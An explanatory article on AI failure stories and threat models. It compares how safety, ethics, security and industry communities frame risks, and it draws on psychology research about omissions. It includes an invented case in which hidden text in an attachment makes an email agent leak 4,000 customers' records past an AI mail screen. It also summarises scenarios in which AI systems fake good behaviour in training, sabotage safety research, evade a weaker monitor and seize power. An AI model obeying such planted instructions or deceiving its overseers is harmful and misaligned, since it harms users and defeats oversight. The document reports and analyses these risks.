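# How Shared Assumptions Shape Which AI Failure Stories Get Written

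## What is an AI failure story, and who writes them?

An AI failure story describes the chain of causes by which artificial intelligence comes to do harm. These stories range from a single paragraph to dozens of pages with dates and characters. Researchers use them to decide what to work on, and companies use them to decide what to test before a release. AI safety researchers, AI ethicists, security experts and AI companies all write them, and the chains of causes they describe differ a good deal between the four groups.

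The term "failure story" comes from AI safety researchers, many of whom publish on the web forum LessWrong. The forum's index *Threat Models (AI)* includes posts with titles such as "Another (outer) alignment failure story" and "Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)". It loosely defines a threat model as a story of how a risk plays out. A more useful, stricter definition is a failure story that systematically states who or what causes the harm, by what means, against what, and under which conditions.

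Rohin Shah's slides, *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divide a threat model into a development model and a risk model. The development model explains how a powerful AI system comes about, and the risk model explains how that system leads to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. Shah gives examples that lack one or the other. The old picture of AI as a "utility maximizer" describes a machine that always picks whichever action scores highest on a fixed goal, and therefore seeks power, resources and its own survival. This risk model suggests remedies, such as building systems that optimise less hard or having them learn the goal from human behaviour. But the picture has no development model, so nobody can estimate how likely such a machine is. With language models, it was plausible that powerful AI would grow out of them, but there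 was no risk model, so nobody could tell which remedy would help.

Shah's own threat model has both halves. Developers train neural networks on many different tasks until the networks acquire general skills. Then the world changes, for instance through a pandemic, and the system adapts competently but no longer does what people want. *Clarifying AI X-risk*, a November 2022 post by members of DeepMind's safety team, uses the same two headings for the threat model its writers found most likely. Its companion, *Threat Model Literature Review*, faults an argument about power-seeking AI for "Lack of development model".

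Security experts used the term first, and they mean something different by it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* describes analysing a particular system by asking four questions: what the team is building, how it could fail, how the team will respond, and whether that response was good enough. The system usually exists or is being designed, whereas Shah's may be years away. Shostack's *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* defines a "threat" as an action that can cause harm, but notes that some security groups use the word for the attacker. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids the term "threat modelling" because it implies an attacker, and many AI risks have none. This objection applies more to the word than to best practice, since the manifesto warns against focusing too much on adversaries.

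A pathway is the chain of causes in a failure story, without the names, dates and setting. Two stories about different companies in different countries can share a pathway. Chin describes each pathway as a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

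A risk taxonomy is a published list that sorts the harms of AI into categories. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 such lists and frameworks. They sorted the entries both by cause (human or AI, intentional or not, before or after deployment) and by area of harm. A taxonomy can name a harm without explaining how it would come about, so a long list may describe few pathways to harm.

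### The four communities

A community, for the purpose of comparing stories, is a group of people who share venues, funders, methods and reference texts.

AI safety research began with worries about machines far more capable than people. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000, and to academics such as Nick Bostrom, who proposed a thought experiment in 2003 about an AI with the goal of making paperclips. The field's best-known funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given it more than $205 million since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists several other funders, including Britain's AI Security Institute. The field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, as *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*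 (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out, and much new work appears as preprints and blog posts. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), an ethnography, examines how the community produces knowledge, including through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In this field, an argument about a system that nobody has built can count as evidence, and so can an experiment on a current model that stands in for a future one. Reputation counts too, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the same ethnography to warn of heavy reliance on trust and a possible monoculture.

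AI ethics gained momentum from harms that had already happened. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces AI ethics to older research on the social effects of algorithms. The field's two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, both date from 2018. Much of the work comes from universities and depends on research grants. An academic whom Bo and colleagues interviewed said that at a conference meant for both AI ethics and AI safety, "the safety groups have money and presence". Ethicists give weight to what affected people report in interviews, fieldwork and participatory research, but such studies are expensive. One interviewee could not run a $300,000 study of people and AI after losing a grant, while another said a computational paper costs under $1,000. In Bo and colleagues' survey of 93 experts, both sociotechnical and technical researchers rated studies of people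 as more useful than benchmarks and simulations, though technical researchers had a weaker preference.

Security experts come to AI from defending ordinary software. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and its *Threat Modeling Project* cites the development process in which Microsoft made threat modelling a key activity. Clients pay for much of the work. Trail of Bits' *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* lists technology, defence, finance and government among the firm's customers and advertises a "real-world attacker mentality". Security experts present their results in client reports, in public guidance and at conferences such as SaTML, which covers secure machine learning. They are most persuaded by a working attack that others can repeat.

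AI companies pay for their research out of revenue and investment, and publish much of it on their own websites. Their most formal failure stories are in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that state which severe risks a company tests its strongest models for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Chin observes that these frameworks generally rely on capability tests, and that the companies' industry body has settled on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own tests, and a policy manager told Bo and colleagues that companies have business reasons to make their models look robust. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.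 This is one anonymous account of one company, but it bears directly on which stories get published.

Many people belong to more than one of these communities. Of the 93 experts whom Bo and colleagues surveyed, 77 identified with more than one research area, though most of the recruiting was done through a conference intended to bring those areas together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, classed 51% of authors with at least two papers as "mixed", using a loose test that a few keywords could satisfy. Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the comparison of safety and ethics papers, holds posts at a university and at Google DeepMind. Ideas also spread beyond the communities they come from. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique from the ethics side, argues that the safety community's notion of catastrophe has shaped the companies' frameworks.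 The boundaries between the communities are also disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the simple view that any project aiming to reduce harm from AI is AI safety. That definition would include most ethicists, but they find it at odds with how safety researchers talk about their own field.

### One leak, told four times

Suppose an energy supplier puts an AI agent, a language model that can operate software by itself, in charge of customer email. The AI company that built the agent trained it to close as many requests as possible without calling in a human. One night the agent opens a document attached to an email, exports the names, addresses and unpaid bills of 4,000 customers, and sends the file to an outside address. A second AI system screens outgoing mail, but it has learned to pass whatever the agent sends, and the supplier finds out nine days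 later.

A safety researcher tells this as a story of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Training rewarded the agent for closing requests, so it learned to close them, and it sent the file because that closed this one. DeepMind calls this fault specification gaming, where the feedback in training rewards the wrong behaviour. The remedies are better feedback, tests in unfamiliar situations and closer monitoring. The researcher worries most about the same flaw in a more capable system, and hardly mentions the 4,000 customers.

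The ethicist's story is about a tenant who is behind on her bills and discovers that her landlord knows. She never agreed to let an AI system read her account, and she can't reach anyone to complain because the supplier cut its call centre when it bought the agent. The remedies in this story are compensation, a human with the power to put things right, a say for customers before deployment, and perhaps no agent at all. The technical cause of the leak makes little difference, since a careless clerk could have done the same to her. Roytburg and Miller report the standard engineering objection that such accounts are hard to turn into changes to a model.

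The security expert's story centers on the document, which contained a hidden instruction in white text on a white page. The agent could not tell an instruction in an attachment from one given by its operator. The expert would call this misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. In this story, the supplier should treat attachments as hostile, limit the agent's access to one customer's record at a time, and require a human's approval for bulk exports. If the document had contained no hidden text and the agent had sent the file anyway, this story would have no culprit.

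The AI company finds a breach of product policy. Its terms forbid using the agent to extract personal data, and its guidance told the supplier to restrict access. It closes the attacker's account, adds a filter and rewrites the guidance. This explanation leaves out the company's own decision to reward closed requests. The leak of 4,000 records also falls far below the thresholds in a typical frontier safety framework.

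| Fact in the case | Safety | Ethics | Security | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded closed requests | Main cause | Sign of cost-cutting | Absent | Absent |
| Hidden instruction in the document | Trigger | Absent | Main cause | Breach of terms |
| Agent could read every record | Made it worse | Customers never agreed | Main thing to fix | Supplier's mistake |
| Customers had nobody to call | Absent | Main cause of harm | Absent | Absent |
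| Mail screen trusted the agent | Absent | Absent | A control that failed | Absent |

All four accounts can be true at once. They differ in which fact counts as the cause, and the repair budget tends to be spent on whatever is named as the cause. The bottom row is an example of multi-agent risk, which is harm that arises from the interaction of several AI systems rather than from any one of them. The security expert would record the screen as a failed control, and nobody would ask how one AI system came to vouch for another. Because the case is invented, it is not evidence of how common such gaps are.

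Accounts of the same real incident can differ. In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta played a part in exposing sensitive company and user data to employees for about two hours. *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a "rogue" agent that gave inaccurate advice and acted without approval. In the trade press, Knowles (2026) reported in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* that the agent gave faulty guidance, which led an engineer to expose the data. The first account is a reason for limits on the agent, while the second is a reason for checks on engineers who follow its advice.

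### Omissions and their innocent explanations

An omission is a pathway that a community does not address, and omissions come in three grades. In the most complete, nobody in the community has named the pathway. In the middle grade, people have named it but given no causal story. For example, DeepMind researchers sorted published threat models into a grid and put question marks where catastrophe would come from several interacting AI systems whose goals had generalised badly, because they had no story for that category. In the mildest grade, a story exists but no test, funding or rule goes with it. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over decisions, is close to this grade. Researchers have published the story, but a technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that the field still needs indicators to measure it.

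None of this need be a fault. Three explanations are innocent, and each leaves traces that a reader can check.

The omission may be a considered judgement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, names four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) and then concentrates on technical approaches to misuse and misalignment. It states this choice openly, so others can dispute it.

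The explanation may be a division of labour. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe collaborations based on the principle "you handle fairness, we handle alignment", and warn that problems between the two can be missed. This explanation therefore holds only if someone in the other group is doing the work.

Or there may be too little evidence to write anything responsible. A governance expert told Bo and colleagues that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet". This excuse is the weakest of the three when it is used for years, because a community won't have evidence about a pathway it never studies. In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use the title phrase for research that goes unfunded or ignored even though social movements or civil society groups say it is worth doing. Their concept provides an outside check, though demand for research doesn't prove that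 the risk is real.

An omission is systematic if it recurs and none of these explanations accounts for it. Most of a community's documents must leave out the pathway, including documents by people who never worked together. It must also be true that nobody in the community gave a reason for leaving it out, no neighbouring community was handling it, and evidence for it was available at the time. Attributing the omission to a shared assumption further requires evidence that the community leaves out pathways that contradict the assumption while covering others that fit it and are no more likely or harmful.

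Published documents are also an imperfect guide to what people have thought of, since the people who write them may know of pathways that no paper describes. Companies vet what their staff release, and the LessWrong index includes a 2024 post on whether people censor themselves when they discuss AI risk.

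## How do shared assumptions keep a pathway out of a story?

A community's failure stories can omit a pathway without anyone deciding to leave it out. Psychologists have run experiments on how people read lists, hold discussions and react to scenarios, and each line of work suggests a way this could happen. Anthropologists and sociologists add two more, based on the kind of group people belong to and how they got into it. None of the experiments involved AI, so applying them to people who write about AI is an inference, though the subjects included professional forecasters and car mechanics.

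### Missing branches go unnoticed

Engineers draw fault trees to work out how a system could fail. The failure goes at the top, and the branches below it are types of cause, which divide into more specific causes. A risk taxonomy for AI has a similar structure. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when branches are missing from a fault tree.

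*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment using a tree diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 failed starts belonged to each branch. Some saw a tree with three of the six missing. If they had fully allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved those branches' whole share into "all other problems". The experimenters later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

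| Who judged the tree | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", while students with the same pruned tree moved 16%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, which is a little harsher than these figures support, although with so few mechanics the difference could be chance. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought it less likely that the car would fail to start at all. The equivalent for AI would be a reader who sees a short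 list of risks and concludes that AI is fairly safe.

The experimenters attributed the error to availability, the tendency to judge something likely when examples come easily to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two alternatives. One was ambiguity about where a cause belongs. A corroded cable might fit under "battery" or "starting system", so when one branch is removed, readers can reasonably assign some of its causes to another. The other was credibility, meaning that readers trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The experiment supported availability and found that ambiguity made the error worse, but credibility played no part.

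*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) proposes instead that people start by giving every listed branch an equal share and then adjust too little. "All other problems" starts at about 14% with seven branches and 25% with four, which is still far below the share it should get. This bias can arise even when people forget nothing. In the paper's five studies, it shrank as people knew more about the subject, which fits the mechanics' somewhat better performance, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

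The two explanations call for different fixes. If availability is the problem, reminding people of the missing causes should help. If people start by giving each category an equal share, the way the list is divided matters more. A funder whose taxonomy has six headings for misuse and one for all social harms would tend to underfund the social harms, even if its staff could name many of them.

The experimenters pruned the tree themselves, so their results describe people reading an incomplete list. They can't explain why a list's author leaves something out, which is the question for AI failure stories. For that, Slovic and colleagues turn to real accidents. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the electrical cables for several safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems, which the designers had meant to be independent. Slovic and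 colleagues call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once, and list it among the pathways that experts tend to overlook. The mail screen that learned to trust the email agent is a similar case. But Slovic and colleagues picked their accidents to illustrate a point, so these examples don't show how often experts miss such failures.

### Groups discuss what everyone already knows

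Someone in a community may know about a missing pathway without getting it into the group's joint account. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students to read about three candidates for student body president, then choose one in groups of four. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones. B and C had four of each, and all three profiles also included neutral facts.

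In some groups, every member read everything. In others, the experimenters divided A's eight good points among the four members, so each person saw only two of them but all four of A's bad points. In one version, each person also saw all four of B's good points but only one of its bad points. Together, the members still had the complete profiles. Psychologists call this set-up a hidden profile because people can see which option is best only by combining what they know.

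Collins reports in *Group deliberation* that groups with full information chose candidate A 83% of the time, while groups with divided information rarely did. Stasser and Titus found that the groups with divided information tended to settle on whichever candidate most members had preferred beforehand. Discussion mostly preserved the members' distorted pictures of the candidates.

Part of the reason is that a fact known to more members has more chances to be mentioned. Suppose each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to only one member then has a 30% chance of coming up. A fact known to all four is missed only if none of them mentions it, so its chance of coming up is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Stasser and Titus argue that people also recall facts that support their current favourite more easily, and feel that they are expected to argue for it.

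The finding has held up well. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) summarises a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which covered 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years. Groups that pooled more of the facts known to only one member made better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56, which is large for this kind of research. The share of discussion spent on such facts correlated more weakly with decision quality, at 0.25.

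Researchers dispute whether poor pooling of information is the main problem. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would fail even if their members exchanged every fact, because people judge new facts by what they already prefer. Hearing other members' preferences also makes people less likely to choose well. In one experiment, 61% of participants who didn't know those preferences found the best option, compared with 28% of those who had heard them. Among groups that met in person, 40% succeeded when they discussed the facts first, compared with 7% when they began by stating preferences.

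If this carries over to AI, inviting an ethicist to a safety workshop might get a neglected pathway mentioned without getting it into the workshop's report. Opening a research team's meeting by asking which threat model everyone finds most likely would also be risky. How far it carries over is unclear, though. The students talked once, about a low-stakes choice that the experimenters had designed to have a best answer. Research communities argue for years, and anyone can later find an idea that one person posted on a forum. Researchers also get credit for telling colleagues something new, which gives them a reason to share that the students lacked.

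### Detail makes a story more convincing and less likely

Failure stories compete for readers, and a detailed story has an advantage because it can seem more likely, even though adding details can't make it more probable. In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports average estimates of 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

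Those averages are in the wrong order. An invasion and a suspension can't both happen unless the suspension happens, so the pair can't be more probable than the suspension alone. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. The forecasters made it again with a 30% fall in American oil consumption, which they rated at 0.22% by itself and 0.36% when a dramatic rise in oil prices came with it. The added event made the outcome easier to believe by supplying a cause.

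A failure story about AI is usually a long conjunction. Take one with five steps:

1. A company trains an AI agent to run its data centres.
2. Training leaves the agent with a goal that nobody intended.
3. The company's tests fail to reveal the goal.
4. The company lets the agent work without supervision.
5. The agent copies itself to computers that the company doesn't control.

Suppose each step has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened. These numbers are invented and probably much too high. The probability of the whole story is the product of the five:

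0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

So a story in which every step looks like a safe bet has a one-in-three chance of coming true. If the writer sets it in a particular year, and that year has a 50% chance given the rest, the chance falls to about 16%, though many readers will find the dated version more convincing.

For omissions, the comparison with stories nobody wrote matters more. If there are ten duller pathways to an equally bad outcome, all independent and each with only a 5% chance, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, which is higher than for the vivid story. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probability by scenario tend to think an outcome at the end of a chain of likely steps is more likely than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways.

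Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist and long-standing critic of this research, argues that many such errors disappear when the questions are about frequencies (how many people out of 100) rather than probabilities. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* lists the conjunction fallacy among the three biases at the centre of that dispute. Tversky and Kahneman also report ways of presenting a problem that reduce the error. This suggests that writers of failure stories could reduce it by presenting their claims differently, but few of the stories use frequencies, and it is hard to see how they could for an event that has never happened.

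The Istanbul result has a more charitable reading. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. Those who read about Poland may simply have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others hadn't considered, which would be a good reason to raise their estimates. This can't be the whole explanation. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's tests, 115 students saw both options side by side, and 58% of them thought a man picked at random was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. But if the charitable reading is right about Istanbul, it makes omissions look worse, because the forecasters without the Polish scenario would have missed that route and made their estimates too low.

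AI safety researchers have known about the problem for a long time. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay that circulates on the field's own forums, Yudkowsky retells the Polish example and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. But people who know about a bias can still fall for it, and there are good reasons to write in detail. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can both stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. A story with dates and steps is also easier to prove wrong. Detail becomes a problem when readers treat the most detailed story as the most probable one.

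### Groups choose dangers that fit their view of society

The mechanisms so far could affect anyone, so they don't explain why different groups would miss different things. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky tried to explain this in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They argued that people face far more dangers than they can attend to, so every society has to choose which ones to focus on. In their view, a society tends to choose dangers that can be used to defend its way of life and to blame people it already distrusts.

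One of Douglas and Wildavsky's examples was the Lele, a people in what was then Zaire. The Lele suffered from many serious diseases, but worried mainly about lightning, infertility and bronchitis, and often blamed these on the wrongdoing of particular people. All the dangers were real, and Douglas and Wildavsky wanted to explain why the Lele focused on these three.

Their main target was the American environmental movement. They divided American society into a centre of hierarchies and markets, which trusts existing institutions, and a border of voluntary groups whose members treat each other as equals. A border group can't easily give its members orders, so it holds them together by pointing to a threat from outside. Pollution by big business suits that purpose well, since it is hidden, possibly irreversible and the fault of the centre. Later writers developed the scheme into four outlooks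 (hierarchical, individualist, egalitarian and fatalist) and called the result the cultural theory of risk.

Applied to AI, this suggests that ethicists critical of corporate power would look for harms that powerful organisations do to people with little say. An AI company would worry about outsiders who abuse its products, because that danger leaves its authority intact. Safety researchers are harder to place. They resemble the environmental groups in being a close-knit community that warns of a catastrophe caused by large companies. But many of them want experts to test and control the technology, which is a hierarchical solution, and quite a few work for the companies.

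This difficulty is the standard objection to the theory. If an analyst can describe the same group as a sect or as a hierarchy, she can wait to see which dangers the group writes about and then choose the description that fits. The theory would then fit any list of risks after the fact, so it would not explain why a group wrote about those risks rather than others.

Cultural theorists can answer this only by classifying people before looking at their fears. Karl Dake, a colleague of Wildavsky's, wrote questionnaires to measure the outlooks separately, and found they were related to people's concerns about technology and the environment. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, later argued that such scores accounted for only a small part of the differences in how people rate risks. Supporters can reply that the theory is about organisations, so a questionnaire sent to individuals is a poor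 test of it. That may be true, but it leaves the theory with little good evidence. For AI, the theory is most safely used to guess whom each community would rather not blame.

### People who already agree are more likely to get in

A group can also become uniform without anyone in it changing their mind. Suppose half of the people interested in AI risk hold some assumption and half reject it. Those who hold it are twice as likely to keep reading the field's main forum. Among those who keep reading, they are twice as likely to win a fellowship, and among the fellows, they are twice as likely to get a job. They then outnumber the others on staff by eight to one. No single step looks like discrimination, but a new hire finds that nearly every colleague holds the assumption.

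Ahmed and colleagues describe an AI safety community in which recruitment and research support each other. Its foundations include ideas from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a moral priority. The community's forums and career advice bring in people who find these ideas persuasive, and its prizes reward work on the questions these ideas raise. Dependence on one large funder could strengthen the effect. So could the community's heavy reliance on trust, since newcomers who let trusted colleagues judge an argument tend to inherit their assumptions.

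The study shows that the channels exist, but it doesn't measure how many people they turn away or what those people would have written about. Agreement alone proves little, since people who study a subject may agree because the arguments are sound. Rejected grant applications would be much better evidence, and so would a study that followed newcomers from before they joined. Sociologists of this kind have also studied AI safety more than the other communities, but ethicists have their own reviewers and reading lists, security experts have clients, and AI companies have commercial reasons to hire people who think the product should exist.

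Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), comes closest to measuring shared belief. Field asked 111 AI experts which AI safety concepts they knew and what they thought of the arguments. Field wanted to explain why experts' P(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, ranges from effectively zero (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

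The experts' answers fell into two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Most experts (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. The experts who knew the fewest safety concepts were also the least worried.

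*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models how AI risk could affect economic growth, infers from this that experts disagree partly because they have had different exposure to the safety arguments. The survey can't establish that, because Field questioned each person only once, and people who were already worried may have sought out the arguments. Friends and colleagues could also have passed on both the vocabulary and the worry. The sample is small compared with that of the AI Impacts survey, which polled thousands of authors from a leading machine learning conference. Field also tested knowledge of one community's concepts, so the survey would record a gap in the knowledge of an expert who has never heard of instrumental convergence, even if that expert knows a great deal about biased hiring software.

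What a writer leaves out depends more on which of the two clusters they belong to than on how worried they are. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will ask who is using it, and someone who thinks of it as an agent will ask what its goals are. Neither question naturally leads them to consider harm from several systems interacting, or from an institution that gradually stops checking what its software does.

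### What each mechanism predicts

Any of these mechanisms can leave a gap in a community's stories, but where the gap appears and what closes it should depend on the mechanism.

| Mechanism | What the omissions should look like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing branches go unnoticed | New lists repeat the gaps of the lists they draw on, and work on a pathway picks up soon after someone gives it a heading | A new heading makes no difference to what people study or fund |
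| Groups discuss shared knowledge | The pathway turns up in interviews, blog posts and papers by one person, but not in joint reports | Joint reports cover as many unusual pathways as individual papers do |
| Detail persuades | The missing pathways are slow, have many small causes and lack a main character | Vague pathways get as much testing and money as vivid ones of similar likelihood and harm |
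| Groups protect their view of society | Each community leaves out harms that it or the institutions it trusts would be to blame for | Communities often write about harms of their own making |
| Like-minded people get in | The gap survives changes of staff and closes when funders or recruiters change | People who came in by other routes leave out the same pathways |

The two explanations also predict different degrees of omission. If groups mainly discuss what all their members already know, someone will have named most of the missing pathways, but without giving a full causal story. If recruitment is the main cause, more of the pathways should never have been named, because the people who would have named them work elsewhere. A pathway that one community never mentions and another treats at length is therefore better evidence of selective recruitment than one that nobody has thought of.

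Some results would fit several rows. A company that doesn't write about its own commercial incentives could be protecting its view of society, hiring people who share that view, or following legal advice. Timing helps most in such cases. If the company starts to cover the pathway after a new taxonomy lists it, the staff were probably not hiding it. If the company still says nothing when the pathway is on every public list, inattention is probably not the reason.

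## What do AI safety researchers write about, and what do they leave out?

AI safety researchers mostly write about AI systems that take power from people. In *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), members of DeepMind's safety team reviewed ten popular threat models. In eight, catastrophe comes from a system that seeks power in ways its designers did not intend, and in the other two it comes from many AI systems interacting. Safety researchers have also written much of the criticism of these stories, so when their best-known work leaves out a pathway, a colleague has often already described it.

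### The main stories

Paul Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to try to do what people want, doubted the popular image of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and conquers the world. His *What failure looks like* (2019) offers a two-part story instead.

Part one is about goals that are easy to measure. A police force can try to reduce crime or reported crime, and reported crime is much easier to measure. An AI system that can try thousands of strategies will find the ones that improve the measure, including hiding failures and discouraging complaints. For a while, people notice this and choose better measures. Eventually the world becomes too complicated for them to keep up, so they leave the choice of measures to AI systems that are also pursuing something measurable. People lose their say over where society is going. They may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly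 because many of them really are getting richer.

Part two adds AI systems that seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of possible behaviours and keeps whatever scores well. A system that seeks influence will score well, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to get influence. Testing for good behaviour may then only select the systems that are best at appearing well behaved. Companies and governments come to depend on these systems. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster makes a few automated systems fail, which sets off other failures, and the influence-seekers stop cooperating because they no longer gain from it. The survivors face many capable systems that they probably can't get rid of.

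Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI is an argument rather than a plot. It concerns systems that outperform the best people at important tasks such as research or persuasion, make plans, and understand how power would help them carry those plans out. As the DeepMind reviewers summarise it, Carlsmith makes six claims about the years up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
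2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power and do enormous damage, for instance more than $1 trillion in total.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

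Each claim's probability assumes that the earlier claims are true. Carlsmith put the first at 65% and all six together at about 5%, so the other five have a combined probability of roughly 8% if the first is true. Six claims at 61% each would also give about 5%. Carlsmith treated 5% as a lower bound and would have added a couple of percentage points for catastrophes that don't fit the six claims.

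The DeepMind team also looked for a threat model that all its members found plausible. They supposed that misaligned AI had caused an existential catastrophe and asked how it had most likely happened. Their answer combines bad feedback in training with goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in unfamiliar situations but pursues the wrong goal. This produces an AI that makes its own plans and seeks power to carry them out. The closest published story was Ajeya Cotra's, in which one company trains one model, "Alex", using ratings from people. Alex works out that it is a model in training and learns what its raters want to see. It behaves well while people are in control and seeks power once their control weakens.

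This consensus falls in the review's largest category, along with five of the ten threat models. The hidden-profile experiments suggest that a group looking for a view everyone can accept tends to settle on what most members already believe. So the consensus is only weak evidence that the less popular pathways are unlikely.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) adds dates and characters to a similar pathway. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to speed up its own research. In February 2027, China steals one of its models. By September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. Agent-4's training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and OpenBrain could check its honesty only in a few areas, so it learned to appear honest while pursuing research and influence for their own sake. It begins to sabotage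 the safety research that might expose it. Company researchers notice and write a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times*. In October, with a Chinese rival two months behind, a committee of company managers and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

The story then splits into two endings. Filan (2026) discussed both with Eli Lifland, one of the writers, in *50*, the fiftieth episode of the podcast AXRP. In the ending they thought more likely, the committee carries on and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. Governments and companies hand more and more decisions to AI, robots build factories that build more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, and people stay in charge. Lifland agreed that humanity gets luckier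 in this version than it should.

### Four assumptions and the reasons for them

Four assumptions recur in these stories: one developer is ahead, the AI acts as a single agent with goals, everything is decided in a short period, and institutions otherwise carry on as they are. The more detailed a story is, the more of these assumptions it makes, because a writer who describes events month by month has to decide, for example, how many companies are in the race.

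| Story | One leading developer | One AI with goals | A decisive period | Institutions carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-measure goals | No | No | No | Yes, but people lose control of them |
| Influence-seekers | No | Many systems | Yes, after a shock | Yes, until they fail |
| Carlsmith's six claims | Not needed | One or more | Not needed | Yes, and they fail to coordinate |
| Alex | Yes | Yes, in many copies | Yes, when control slips | Yes, and companies race |
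| OpenBrain | Yes | Yes, in many copies | Yes, autumn 2027 | Partly |

The plot of *AI 2027* depends heavily on one company being ahead. OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind, so no outsider has an AI capable enough to examine Agent-4, and the company has to rely on the weaker Agent-3 to monitor it. The lead also helps explain why Agent-4 doesn't try to escape. Inside OpenBrain, it has enormous computing power and will soon be advising the government, whereas outside it would have few chips and might get caught. Filan suggested that this reasoning would be weaker if three companies were equally advanced, since an AI that captured one of them might have only a third of the influence over the government. Lifland was unsure, because officials might still trust one company far more than the others.

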